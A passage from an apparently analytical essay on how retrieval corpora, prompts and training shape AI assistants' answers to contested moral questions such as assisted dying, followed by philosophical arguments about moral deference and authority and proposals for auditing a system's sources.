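Triedman and Shmatikov also gave each model an "open-mindedness" score from 0 to 100. On the ten most disputed issues, Grok 3 scored highest (10.58) and Grok 3 mini lowest (5.67). The score is not an estimate of *w*, because it counts a change only if the model's most common answer flips, so a drop from 95% support to 55% would not count. But *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) also found Grok 3 mini the most persistent of nine models, on 24 political issues. Its tests included putting a short counterargument before the question and asking the question in another language. A Mistral model changed its stance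 on 19 of the 24 issues.

An argument that shifts one model's answer may not shift another's. In MILLSTONE, the median correlation between the effects of individual arguments on two models was 0.72 when the models were from the same family and 0.51 when they were from different families. If the hospital checks its corpus with one model and then buys another, it should repeat the check.

### Whether the content of the arguments matters

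A model might change its answer simply because the prompt contains opinionated text, even if that text is irrelevant. Cisneros-Velarde (2026), in *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, tested this on five models, including gpt-oss-120b and Llama 3.3 70B, using 30 political, historical and religious questions and 132 one-sentence arguments. When asked for a direct yes or no, Llama 3.3 70B agreed with the chosen viewpoint on 10% of questions when given no arguments and on 43% when given arguments. When the arguments belonged to a different question, agreement fell to about 7%. A swap test should include a similar control, with passages that are equally one-sided but irrelevant.

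In this study, most answers that began as negative or neutral stayed that way, so these models followed the arguments much less than Haiku did on statues. The arguments were also much thinner, with no evidence or citations. The form of the question mattered too. When asked to confirm the viewpoint with yes or no, the models were neutral on nearly every question, with or without arguments. An operator who tested only that wording would conclude the passages had no influence.

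### What a stance score leaves out

An answer that takes no side can still favour one through the arguments it includes and the space it gives them. In *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026) asked eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, open questions on 28 contested topics without giving them any passages. The researchers compared each answer with a list of 243 arguments that a professional debater had written for both sides, and recorded which arguments the answer included, which remained when the model had to be brief, and how many words each received.

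On social topics, all eight models favoured the libertarian side by all three measures. They opened with a libertarian argument in 62.5% of answers on average, and they were more likely to raise an authoritarian argument only to dismiss it. On economic topics they leaned left, except that Grok 4's choice of arguments showed no left lean after the researchers adjusted for a slight imbalance in the list.

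Support for assisted dying would probably count as libertarian on this scale. The hospital's model could therefore mention both sides, score 0 for stance, and still put the permissive case first and explain it at greater length. A swap test that records only the verdict would miss this, so the operator should also compare the order and length of the arguments. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan did not judge whether the arguments given more emphasis were better.

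### How instructions change the weight

The best evidence from newer models concerns facts. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave five models 450 factual questions, such as who directed a certain film, each with a sentence that stated a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the wrong answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. When the model gave its own answer before seeing the sentence, the figure fell to 85.1% for Claude and 84.0% for GPT-5.5. When told to use their own knowledge, the five models followed the sentence between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model.

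The models were also harder to sway when the fact was well known. After committing to an answer, Llama 4 Maverick abandoned it for 84.6% of the most obscure facts and 53.8% of the most familiar. Any model has been trained on a lot of text about assisted dying, so its default stance might be similarly hard to shift. That is a guess, because a moral stance is not a memorised fact.

An instruction that sounds cautious can make a model follow its passages more. Lai and Huang (2026) compared two prompts in *FutureBench*. The first let models use both the passage and their own knowledge, and choose the answer they believed if the two conflicted. The second told them to check whether the passage was reliable, then either answer from it or abstain. For events from before the models' training ended, GPT-5.1 adopted a planted false answer 42.7% of the time with the first prompt and 74.8% with the second.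 The rate for o4-mini rose from 33.9% to 87.0%.

This is probably because the second prompt called for a check of the passage but also gave the passage priority. A plausible falsehood can pass the check and then take priority over the model's own knowledge. A third prompt, which warned of misleading passages and gave priority to the model's own knowledge, recovered 82.5% to 98.9% of the correct answers that the second prompt had lost.

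That remedy is harder to apply to a contested question because there is no correct answer to recover. If the hospital tells its model to trust its own knowledge over the passages, the model's default stance has more influence on the answer, and if it tells the model to answer from the passages, the judgement of the publisher and the search vendor has more influence. A single line in the prompt, which the patient doesn't see, can shift influence from one company to another without the patient noticing.

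### The COVID-19 treatment studies

Two studies from 2026 looked at retrieval in medicine. In *Uncovering Ideological Bias in RAG with Lexical Multidimensional Analysis*, Salari, Nunes Delfino and colleagues (2026) collected 1,117 academic articles from 2020 to 2022. Some promoted treatments that health regulators had not approved, such as hydroxychloroquine, and the others followed mainstream science. The researchers used groups of word pairs that tended to occur together to identify three dimensions of discourse, each with two ends. The experiment used only 30 texts, five from each end of each dimension.

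GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-7B answered questions with and without passages from these texts. The researchers measured how closely the answers resembled the texts, using the cosine similarity of their embeddings. For texts that endorsed hydroxychloroquine and similar drugs, average similarity rose from 0.80 without retrieval to 0.87 with it. For texts about research ethics, it stayed at 0.78.

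These figures are weak evidence about an answer's stance, because an answer that quotes a paper on hydroxychloroquine to reject it would resemble the paper too. The standard retrieval prompt also included an instruction to use only the passages, so the comparison combines the effect of that instruction with that of the passages.

The clearest change of position in the study came from a prompt alone, with no passages supplied. Gemini first answered that rigorous trials had found no significant benefit from combining hydroxychloroquine with azithromycin, an antibiotic. The researchers then described the discourse that favoured the drugs and told Gemini to reflect it, and it answered that the combination "can be an effective treatment option".

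In the sequel, Salari, Amamou and colleagues (2026), in *How Temperature Shapes Ideological Discourse in Retrieval-Augmented Generation?*, varied the temperature, a setting that controls how often a system picks a less likely word. If the model gives fragment *i* a raw score *z*ᵢ, then at temperature *T* the system picks it with probability

$$P(i)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If two fragments have scores that differ by 1, the system is about 22,000 times as likely to pick the higher-scoring one at a temperature of 0.1, but only about 3 times as likely at 0.9.

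The researchers ran the same four models at five temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9. Similarity to the texts was generally lowest at 0.1, but the differences were small. Qwen, which followed the texts most closely, stayed between 0.85 and 0.864 in similarity of meaning. The wording of the prompt mattered more. On a standard measure of effect size, prompt type had an effect of 0.57 to 0.70, compared with 0.16 to 0.24 for temperature. Telling GPT-4o-mini to stay strictly neutral made its answers less like the texts, more in vocabulary than in meaning. An operator who wants to limit the influence of its passages should therefore start with the prompt, though an instruction to be neutral may change the words more than the substance.

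### Losing "I do not know"

Passages can also make a model more likely to give a definite answer. *No Free Lunch* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used a set of questions about social groups, some of which leave out the information needed to answer. A question might mention an old person and a young person and ask which one is forgetful, without giving any evidence, so the right answer is "unknown". Even after the researchers removed every biased example from the corpus, retrieval reduced the share of "unknown" answers from about 32% to 21% for GPT-4o and from about 34% to 21% for GPT-4o mini.

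Hu and colleagues think the retrieved information made the models more confident. A simpler possibility is that the models copied the pattern of giving a definite answer, since the cleaned corpus contained only questions with enough information, paired with their correct answers. A medical ethics collection could have the same effect if most of its essays reach a firm conclusion.

Claude Opus 4 showed a similar change in MILLSTONE. Without arguments in the prompt, it refused to take a position on gun control in 83.3% of its answers. It stopped refusing when the prompt contained arguments, even when Triedman and Shmatikov supplied equal numbers for each side. The formula doesn't account for this, because it implies that balanced passages leave a model's willingness to answer unchanged. A developer may train a model to be reticent on contested questions, as Anthropic says it wants its models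 to be, but an operator may undo some of that reticence just by adding a search.

The prompt can also make a model more cautious about the passages it is given. When Lai and Huang told models to check the passage and allowed them to abstain, GPT-5.1's accuracy with true passages fell from 92.3% to 62.5%, almost entirely because it abstained more often. An operator can probably restore some caution this way, but the model may then abstain when the passages do support an answer.

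### Training that makes a model harder to steer

A developer's training can affect a model's default stance and its ability to depart from that stance. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) studied this in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, using GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4. They used post-training, the later stage of training, to push copies of each model towards one side of six cultural divides, such as individualism versus collectivism. The training used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions.

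The trained side soon dominated the default answers, including on topics that the training had not covered. Standard theory explains why a slight preference among raters can have such a large effect. Suppose every answer on side A earns a rating at least Δ higher than every answer on side B, and let *β* measure how strongly the training pursues high ratings instead of keeping the model close to its starting point. At the optimum,

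$$\frac{P_{\text{after}}(A)}{P_{\text{after}}(B)}\;\ge\;e^{\beta\Delta}\,\frac{P_{\text{before}}(A)}{P_{\text{before}}(B)}$$

If *β*Δ is 3, a model that was evenly divided ends up on side A at least 95% of the time. A large enough *β* produces this result even if the difference in ratings is tiny.

As training went on, the models increasingly gave the trained answer even when the prompt described the opposing value and instructed them to answer by it. Usually they could no longer identify which of the two answers matched that value, though in a smaller number of cases they could identify it and still gave the trained answer. When the researchers trained Llama 3.1 further, only on recognising the matching answer, its success at both recognising that answer and giving it on request rose from near zero to over 90%, and it largely kept its trained default. So a developer can give a model a firm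 default and still preserve its ability to represent other views.

Dierking and colleagues steered the models with instructions, not with retrieved arguments. A model that can't recognise which decision follows from a value might also misread an essay defending that value, but they did not test this. They also do not present their models as typical of commercial ones, whose training combines many aims. Passages can still influence recent models, as the study of true but one-sided documents found. None of the studies in this section tested the leading models of late 2026 on contested moral questions, so a hospital that uses one would have to run the swap test itself.

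## Whether handing over the judgement can be justified

A company that answers from a corpus still influences the answer through its choice of texts, its search settings and its model's default stance. It may believe all the same that this is fairer than giving its own view. The argument for delegating the judgement has three premises:

1. A contested question has no agreed answer.
2. A company that answers millions of people lacks the standing to impose its own answer on them.
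3. A corpus with independent authority can supply an answer that is not the company's.

The conclusion that the company should answer contested questions from such a corpus doesn't quite follow, because an assistant could also avoid imposing the company's view by refusing to answer or by describing the main positions. The conclusion also depends on the assumption that people are better off with an answer from the corpus than with a refusal or a description. That is plausible for a patient who wants to know what their church teaches, but less so for one who wants to think the matter through.

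### Who decides that there is no agreement

Whether a question has an agreed answer depends on whom you ask. Members of a right-to-die society agree that assisted dying can be permissible, and Catholic bishops agree that it can't. The question is contested only in a wider group that includes both, so someone has to choose which group to consider. The hospital could consider its patients, the country's doctors or the world's moral philosophers, and some of these groups may be much less divided than others.

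Counting opinions is not enough to justify handing over the judgement. Educated people disagreed about slavery two centuries ago, and a company that delegated every disputed question to a corpus from that time would have retrieved defences of it. A company can avoid this by treating slavery as a closed question, as OpenAI's rules did, but then it is making a moral judgement before any search begins.

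The first premise is also compatible with there being a right answer. *In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) gives the example of a painting that some distinguished experts attribute to Monet and others call a fake. Their disagreement doesn't change who painted it. Similarly, people can disagree about assisted dying even if one side is right.

Someone who believes there are no moral truths to find should stop making moral judgements altogether, as Hills (2013) points out in *Moral Testimony*. A sceptic who argues on this basis that moral disputes are different would therefore have to give up the second premise too, since the claim that a company lacks the standing to impose its views is itself a moral judgement.

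The difference between "no agreed answer" and "no right answer" matters in practice for the hospital. If assisted dying is wrong, a one-sided corpus that opposes it gives correct answers, while a balanced corpus leaves some patients unsure about something they could have got right. The hospital has no accepted way to find out whether assisted dying is wrong, and that is a better reason for caution than the idea that there is no right answer.

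### Whether a company may give its own answer

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) defends something close to the second premise without denying that moral truth exists. He starts from what the philosopher John Rawls called the fact of reasonable pluralism, that people hold different but reasonable beliefs about value. Rawls thought these differences would persist even among careful people of good faith, partly because experience affects how they weigh the same considerations. A nurse who has watched painful deaths and a disabled person whom strangers have told "I couldn't live like that" may well weigh the arguments about assisted dying differently.

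Gabriel argues that even if we became confident that one moral theory was true, we probably couldn't convince everyone else with evidence and reason alone. Building AI on that theory would impose its values on people who reject it, and with a powerful technology this could become a form of domination. He therefore looks for a fair way to choose principles for AI, given that people will go on disagreeing.

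But Rawls was writing about the state, which can force people to obey and which few can easily leave. An assistant can't force a patient to do anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes practical authorities, whose directives are reasons to act, from theoretical authorities, whose judgements, such as a doctor's diagnosis, are reasons to believe something. The assistant is at most a theoretical authority. Newspapers publish opinions on assisted dying without special standing, and a company could argue that it may do the same if it makes clear that the opinion is its own.

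How people respond to AI advice weakens the comparison with newspapers. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, gave British participants everyday dilemmas, such as whether to sell a laptop to an uncle for the agreed $200 or to an online buyer for $300. In one of their studies, participants answered before and after reading an AI's recommendation of the selfish option. A recommendation without reasons moved their answers about 7 points towards selfishness on the study's scale, and adding good reasons made no significant difference. Absurd reasons, for example that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated, moved answers about 7 points the other way.

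People apparently check that the advice is not ridiculous and then partly follow it. The effect was modest and the stakes were low, but Landes and his co-authors think it plausible that people would defer more on complicated questions in bioethics. A company whose model gave the same opinion to millions of people could therefore shift public opinion without offering anyone a good reason. A hospital's model would reach fewer people, but its patients may be too ill to seek advice elsewhere.

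The second premise is therefore fairly plausible, but it gives us reason to doubt the third. If the hospital may not impose an answer on its patients, it is hard to see why it may impose the texts that largely determine the answer.

### The regress objection

Choosing the corpus requires the kind of contested judgement that the corpus was supposed to spare the hospital. If someone asks why the hospital chose a secular publisher's ethics texts and not a Catholic publisher's, it needs a standard to justify the choice, such as academic reputation. But a Catholic patient could object that academic reputation depends on what academics already believe, and ask why the hospital used that standard. If the hospital appoints a committee to pick the standard, the patient can ask who picked the committee.

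Everyday knowledge faces a similar regress. Howell (2012) points out in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* that if we had to know a source was reliable before we could learn anything from it, we would need a second source to confirm the first, a third to confirm the second, and so on, and we would never know anything. In practice we ask strangers for directions and believe them unless something seems wrong. The hospital might say that it trusts its publisher in the same way.

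The problem with this reply is that something does seem wrong. The hospital knows that experts disagree about assisted dying and that another publisher's texts would give a different answer. That disagreement is a reason not to trust one publisher on this subject without further support, even if it doesn't explain everything that is odd about relying on others for moral beliefs. Howell doubts that it does, because relying on others for a belief nobody disputes, such as that torturing people for fun is wrong, seems at least as odd.

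Checking the publisher's record wouldn't help the hospital much in choosing between permissive and opposing publishers. As Howell says, one could test a source on questions whose answers one knows and then rely on it for others. But here the known answers would concern matters such as confidentiality and informed consent, on which the two kinds of publisher mostly agree, so both would pass.

The regress shows that nobody can choose a corpus without making a value judgement. The choices need not be equally bad, though, because some value judgements are easier for opponents to accept than others. Defenders of delegation mainly suggest stopping the regress at a fair procedure or at the user's own choice.

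### Stopping at a fair procedure

One procedure Gabriel considers is to look for what Rawls called an overlapping consensus, a set of principles that people accept for different reasons. Human rights are a good candidate. Some people support them because they think life is sacred, and others because they think rights promote welfare. But both sides of the assisted-dying debate appeal to human rights, one to the right to life and the other to the right to make private decisions, so agreement on a list of rights wouldn't answer the patient's question.

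Gabriel raises a similar worry about published guidelines on AI ethics. A review of 84 documents found that they converged on five principles, including justice and transparency, but differed substantially over what the principles meant. The shared words may hide disagreement, as "dignity" does in the debate about assisted dying. Companies had also written the largest share of the documents, and some regions, including Africa, were underrepresented. A corpus can appear to show consensus because only some people wrote its texts.

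Rawls's veil of ignorance is a different kind of procedure, in which we work out what principles people would choose if they did not know their own moral beliefs or their place in society. Suppose people had to choose rules for the hospital's corpus without knowing whether they would turn out to be a devout Catholic, someone dying of motor neurone disease or a disabled person who fears pressure to die. They would probably reject a corpus that served only one of these people, and would want patients to know where an answer came from. It is less clear that they would agree on assisted dying itself, so the veil seems more useful for choosing a corpus's rules than its verdicts.

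Imagined agreement may not satisfy real patients. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, argue that the legitimacy of shared principles depends on first recognising people's right to discuss and influence them. The hospital could have patients, staff, chaplains and disability groups choose the texts together and publish their reasons. People could still dispute who sat on the panel, but agreeing on a panel is probably easier than agreeing on assisted dying. People also often accept a result they dislike if they had a fair say in it, as most voters do when they lose an election. Such a panel could stop the regress in practice, even if a determined critic could continue it.

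### Stopping at the user's choice

The other suggestion is to let users choose the corpus. If a Catholic patient picks a Catholic corpus, the hospital hasn't imposed Catholic teaching on anyone. This is the simplest answer to the second premise, and it works best for people who already belong to a tradition.

The hospital can't assume that everyone who uses the assistant has made such a choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the philosopher A. John Simmons's conditions for treating silence or inaction as consent. Everyone must understand that the behaviour counts as consent, and it must be clear how and when to give it. Consenting must not be difficult, and refusing must not do the person too much harm. A patient who types a question into the only assistant on the ward, without knowing that it has a corpus, does not meet even the first condition. The encyclopedia also recounts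 David Hume's comparison with a man carried onto a ship while asleep. Staying aboard does not show that he accepts the captain's authority, because his only alternative is to jump into the sea. A patient confined to bed has safer alternatives, but perhaps only a few.

Letting users choose the corpus has limits, even when the choice is real. Users can choose only from the corpora an operator offers, and a list with three secular options and one religious one already reflects a view about what matters. People who choose a corpus that matches their beliefs may never see the best argument against those beliefs. An answer can also affect people who didn't choose the corpus, such as a father whose daughter relies on the answer when she advises him.

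### What could make a corpus ground truth

A corpus can be used as ground truth for scoring answers. Whether it could also be ground truth in the sense that its answer is correct depends on what makes a moral claim true, and philosophers disagree about that too.

A moral realist holds that there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks. For a realist, the hospital's corpus can only be evidence about those facts, as a medical textbook is evidence about a disease. It deserves trust if its authors are good at finding moral facts. A system that matched the corpus perfectly would show only that it agreed with the authors.

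For a relativist, a moral claim is true or false relative to the norms of some community. An accurate record of those norms would then be very close to ground truth, and the survey answers in ValuesRAG would be direct evidence of what is right for the respondents' communities. But the patient may be a citizen of a country that allows assisted dying, a member of a church that forbids it and a member of a disability group that is divided over it, so the relativist still has to say which community's norms apply. A crude version of relativism would also let whoever governs a country decide how AI should behave there, which Gabriel rejects.

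Expressivists think that moral claims express attitudes, such as disapproval or acceptance of a norm, rather than describing facts. On this view, the corpus records its authors' attitudes, and the hospital would be endorsing those attitudes, and so taking a side, by calling it ground truth. Expressivists can still give weight to other people's judgements. Sliwa cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who held that, under the right conditions, the fact that someone else finds a norm credible is a reason to accept it.

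A constructivist says that the correct moral principles are those people would agree on under a suitable procedure, perhaps behind a veil of ignorance. On this view, a corpus would be ground truth only to the extent that it recorded the principles the procedure would produce. The minutes of a well-run citizens' assembly might come closer than a collection of journal articles, although its members would know their own age, health and religion, which a veil of ignorance would hide from them.

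An operator can't choose between these four theories without taking a position on another contested question. But under all four, adding a text to a corpus doesn't make it correct.

### Moral deference

Even a reliable corpus might be the wrong way to settle a moral question. Howell imagines an app, Google Morals, that answers moral questions as easily as Google Maps gives directions. Howell sees nothing wrong with depending on Google Maps, but thinks there is something wrong with depending on Google Morals, even if moral truths exist and some people know them. The app would encourage moral deference, accepting a moral claim because someone else holds it, without grasping the reasons.

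Howell finds some kinds of deference more troubling than others. It seems harmless for a patient to rely on the assistant for a fact that affects a moral conclusion, such as how well drugs control pain in the last weeks of life. It is somewhat more troubling for a patient to rely on an adviser to work out what the patient's own values imply. Howell's example is a priest who helps a believer weigh the duty not to lie against the duty to honour one's parents, acting as a kind of moral calculator. This is especially troubling if the person doesn't know which values went into the calculation. The most troubling kind is adopting a new basic value just because the adviser holds it.

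The philosopher Sarah McGrath discussed the problem in *The puzzle of pure moral deference* (2009) and later used it to challenge moral realism. If some moral facts are hard to discover, some people should be better at discovering them, and relying on those people should seem no stranger than relying on a geographer. It does seem stranger, so the realist has to explain why.

Hills explains it by distinguishing moral knowledge from moral understanding. Someone who understands why an action is right can follow an explanation of it, explain it in their own words, draw the conclusion from the reasons, and give the reasons for the conclusion. They can also do this for similar cases. Suppose the assistant tells a patient that assisted dying is permissible for the terminally ill. If the patient can't say whether the same reasons apply to someone with severe depression, they have little moral understanding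 of the answer.

According to Hills, understanding is also part of acting well. A shopkeeper who gives customers the right change only because someone said it was right does the right thing, but the action lacks moral worth because the shopkeeper is not responding to the reasons that make it right. Hills thinks deference is usually less than ideal, but accepts that it is sometimes the best option, for example for people with good reason to distrust their own judgement.

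Sliwa sees no general problem with relying on moral advice. People often ask friends for it. A couple might wonder, for example, whether it is fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more towards their wedding. They know their own interest in the answer may bias them, so they do well to rely on someone who has no such interest. Sliwa also thinks some people are better than others at noticing unfairness, much as an experienced doctor is better at reading X-rays. A patient who fears being a burden might have a reason like the couple's to consult someone else.

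But Sliwa makes an exception for controversial questions. In one of her cases, Eleanor comes to believe that eating meat is wrong because a reliable friend says so. Sliwa thinks this is a mistake, because many other reliable people disagree, and Eleanor would have believed the opposite had she asked one of them. The hospital's patient is in Eleanor's position, except that the hospital chooses the source. So even Sliwa, a leading defender of moral testimony, would advise the patient not to rely on one source to settle this question.

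*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* gives another explanation for the unease: we are wary of deferring to people who are no better placed to judge than we are. This fits the hospital quite well. The people who wrote its texts know far more than the patient about law and medicine, and the patient should probably believe them on both. It is much less clear that they know better than the patient whether a life is worth continuing.

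These objections are weaker if the assistant gives reasons and the patient thinks about them. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can produce understanding when it is cooperative and not merely deferential. A corpus has an advantage because its passages can contain arguments that the patient can question over several turns. But when Landes and his co-authors supplied good reasons with the advice, people followed it no more than when it came without reasons. An operator therefore shouldn't assume that patients who receive arguments will use them to reach their conclusions.

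The hospital defers to the corpus too. Howell distinguishes deferring in belief from deferring in action, as when he wears the shirt his wife recommends without forming a view about it. The hospital can pass on the publisher's answer without believing it. Whether this is innocent depends partly on the motive. Sliwa describes a woman who always asks her mother for moral advice so that she can blame her mother if things go wrong, and a company could use a corpus to shift blame in the same way.

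### Raz's test of authority

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offers a more exact test in *The Problem of Authority* (2006), where he asks what could justify subjecting one's will to someone else's. His main answer, the normal justification thesis, is that one person normally has authority over another if the second would comply better with the reasons that already apply to them by following the first person's directives than by trying to follow those reasons directly. The assistant gives answers, not orders, but we can use the same test to judge when a patient would do well to follow its answers.

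If the patient asks whether it is safe to take two painkillers together, handing over the judgement to the assistant is probably justified. The patient has good reasons to relieve the pain and avoid harm, and will do both better by following a good pharmacology corpus than by guessing. Researchers can check this against patient outcomes.

If the patient asks whether assisted dying is permissible, the test stops being useful, because people disagree about which reasons apply and the result depends on which ones they accept. Someone who thinks there is a decisive reason never to kill intentionally will say that a corpus opposing assisted dying passes and a permissive one fails, while someone who gives priority to the patient's choice will say the reverse. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, raises a related problem for Raz's theory, that people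 may be unable to settle whether following an authority has improved their conformity with reason. She calls this vagueness about right reason.

Raz adds an independence condition, which requires that it be better to do what the reasons support on a matter than to decide it for oneself. Placani gives the easy case of a yacht club that bans inflatable toys from its marina, where a member who doesn't care about the toys loses little by letting the board decide. A decision about one's own death is close to the opposite, though an exhausted patient might still prefer to leave it to someone else. Placani thinks people may sometimes be unable to compare the value of getting a decision right with the value of making it themselves.

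Raz also thought that authorities should base their directives on reasons that already apply to the people they direct. A hospital that chose its texts mainly to reduce the risk of lawsuits would fail this requirement, even if the texts happened to be good.

Finally, people must be able to know that an authority meets the conditions. Raz considered belief in an authority haphazard if the person has no trustworthy grounds for it. A patient who doesn't know the corpus exists has no such grounds. A notice naming the publisher would let the patient look into the publisher, but it would not show that the publisher's judgement was better than the patient's own.

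Under Raz's test, authority depends on the person and the question, so the same corpus can have authority in one case and lack it in another. If a new nurse asks the assistant for the hospital's policy on assisted dying, the nurse should follow the answer, provided the policy document is up to date. The nurse's patient has no similar reason to accept the policy as a moral verdict.

A corpus that fails the test might still have some legitimacy because of how people chose it. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that the normal justification thesis does not capture when a democratic authority is legitimate. If that is right, a panel that gave patients a fair say could have a claim to choose the hospital's texts even if nobody could show that its choices led to better decisions. But the panel would presumably have to review its choices from time to time, since voters who lose an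 election can try again at the next one.

### Agreement on cases without agreement on principles

Perhaps the hospital could avoid much of this by building its corpus from cases that nearly everyone judges alike. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares AI models with judges and discusses what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an incompletely theorised agreement. People may accept the same decision in a case even though they could never agree on a principle to explain it.

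Caputo sees two advantages in using cases. First, they make vague values more specific. A model given only the word "fairness" will interpret it according to its training, while decided cases show what people took fairness to require. Second, cases may leave more room for minorities. When Anthropic asked about a thousand members of the public to help write principles for a model, the most widely supported principles would have governed the model for everyone, including people who had opposed them. Caputo has since begun working with the *Case Repositories* researchers, so he is not a neutral judge of the method. He concedes, however, that a model still interprets cases through its own idea of justice and that the model's creators choose the cases.

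A larger problem is that the agreed cases may not settle the one in dispute. The table shows how people commonly apply two principles to four cases, though some would apply them differently.

| Case | Respect a competent patient's choice | Never intentionally cause death |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor turns off a ventilator because the patient refuses further treatment | Permissible | Permissible |
| A doctor gives a dying patient the morphine they ask for to relieve pain, though it may shorten their life | Permissible | Permissible |
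| A doctor gives a lethal injection to a patient who wants to live | Wrong | Wrong |
| A doctor gives a lethal drug to a competent patient who asks for it | Permissible | Wrong |

Supporters and opponents of assisted dying could agree on the first three cases, and the hospital could put all three in its corpus. A model that tried to extend the pattern to the fourth would have to decide whether the patient's request or the doctor's intention matters more, which can't be determined from the first three. Caputo describes the same situation in law. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that rules have a core of clear meaning and an uncertain edge. Contested questions are almost by definition at that edge, where Hart thought judges must make "a fresh choice between open alternatives".

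Agreement on cases is still useful. The third case rules out some extreme answers, and a larger collection might narrow the dispute further, for example by showing that nearly everyone wants a waiting period wherever assisted dying is legal. But any verdict in the corpus on the fourth case comes from one side of the dispute.

### Reporting a view and endorsing it

The third premise looks more plausible if the assistant only reports what others think. "The Catholic Church teaches that assisted dying is wrong" is a claim about the Church, and anyone can check it against the Church's documents. The hospital can make that claim without having any authority on the moral question of whether assisted dying is wrong.

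If an assistant's corpus were changed from Catholic texts to those of the United Church of Canada, it could first report that the Catholic Church condemns assisted dying and then report the United Church's more accepting view. Both reports would be true and consistent with each other. If the assistant instead stated each view as its own, without naming the church, its answers would conflict, and a patient would have no way to tell that the conflict came from the change of texts.

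The shorter wording does little harm to a believer who chose the corpus. Someone who opens a Catholic app and reads "assisted dying is wrong" will understand it as a statement of Catholic teaching. In Howell's terms, the app works out what the believer's own values imply, as the priest did. The believer has also consented to the source and can judge its standing in the Church. A believer who disagrees with official teaching would still want to hear about dissenting theologians such as Küng.

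A patient who doesn't know there is a corpus will probably take the same sentence to be the hospital's advice or an impartial finding. If the patient doesn't share the values in the texts, following the advice means adopting a new basic value without noticing, which is the kind of deference Howell finds most troubling. If the patient is Catholic, the answer may match what their priest would have told them. Howell allows for such a case, in which an adviser uses a person's own values without the person knowing it. But the patient would have been just as likely to trust an answer drawn from texts they reject.

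The hospital therefore owes this patient at least attribution, but attribution doesn't guarantee a fair answer. An assistant that reports only the Catholic view can be accurate in every sentence and still give the impression that no other serious view exists. Patients may also treat a report as a recommendation. Landes and his co-authors found that a bare recommendation shifted people's answers, though they did not test whether a report of someone else's view has the same effect.

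It is also hard for an assistant to keep to reporting throughout a conversation. After hearing what several traditions teach, the patient may ask, "So is it wrong or not?" An assistant that can only report would have to say that it has no verdict. If it gives one, the verdict depends on how the model weighs the passages against its default stance, and the hospital ends up endorsing an answer.

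## How the choice of sources can be audited

An answer that names its source still doesn't show which views the operator left out, or why. Finding that out requires examining how the system produced the answer, and five kinds of record would help.

| Record | What it shows | What outsiders can learn from citations |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus inventory, with the rules for including and excluding texts | Which views the system could have found, and why others are missing | Some of the texts, but not the rules or the texts that no answer cites |
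| Version history | What the corpus contained on the day of an answer | Changes to a cited web page, if an archive kept copies |
| Ranking settings | Why the model received some texts and not others | Very little, though repeated questions may reveal a pattern |
| System prompt | Whether the operator told the model to take a side or to use only the passages | Nothing, but some companies publish it and some models repeat it |
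| Log of retrieved passages | What the model read before it wrote a particular answer | The passages the answer cites, but not the others |

An auditor can learn more from the rules for inclusion than from the list of texts. Suppose a hospital admits to its corpus only peer-reviewed articles in English from the past ten years. The rule mentions no viewpoint, but it excludes pastoral letters and most statements by disability groups. An auditor with only the list would see that such texts were missing but have to guess whether someone had rejected them or nobody had thought of them.

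When a patient complains in June about an answer from March, the auditor needs the version history to see the corpus, the model and the prompt as they were in March. Each log entry should therefore record the versions of all three.

With all five records, an auditor can tell which step introduced a lean. In the earlier example, the hospital's ten texts were evenly divided, but the top five passages had a mean stance of +0.6. If the answer scored +0.4, the ranking introduced the lean and the model reduced it a little. Adding more opposing texts might not help, because they could also rank too low to reach the top five. If the whole corpus had averaged +0.6, the hospital would need to look at its choice of texts instead.

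The logs also contain what patients typed, which may include a diagnosis or a wish to die. The hospital could protect patients' privacy by giving an outside auditor only the retrieved passages and answers for a set of test questions. The auditor would then have to trust that the system handles real questions the same way.

### What citations can reveal

Most outsiders can see only the citations, which are poor evidence of what produced a single answer. A model may read five passages and cite only two, or cite a source that doesn't support what it wrote. States United's *AI and Elections* mentions a 2026 study, commissioned by the New York Times, in which Google's AI Overview frequently gave answers that its cited sources did not support.

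Citations are more useful to an auditor in bulk, especially when there is a baseline to compare them with. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, collected the sources that AI answers cited and the links that ordinary search engines returned. State-controlled and state-aligned media appeared at largely similar rates in both. Without the comparison, a reader might have blamed the chatbots for a pattern that also appears in ordinary search.

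A large number of answers can also help to separate a source that the operator has excluded from one that merely ranks low. If a source would normally appear in a share *r* of answers, and the answers are independent, the chance that it appears in none of *n* answers is

$$P(\text{never cited})=(1-r)^n$$

Axios collected seven answers from Truth Search AI. A source that normally appears in 5% of answers has a 70% chance of being absent from all seven, and a less than 5% chance of being absent from 60. Even if a source is absent from 60 answers, the operator may have ranked it very low without removing it. A tester could check more directly by asking for a named article that only that source published.

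### NewsGuard's audit of election answers

NewsGuard ran a larger audit of this kind before the November 2026 US midterm elections. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that NewsGuard's analysts collected 168 answers to election prompts from seven chatbots. They looked for citations of partisan websites that resemble local news, using six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites. At least one such site appeared in 48.2% of the answers, and only one answer labelled a cited site as partisan. In 7.7% of the answers, the only source named in the text was a partisan site.

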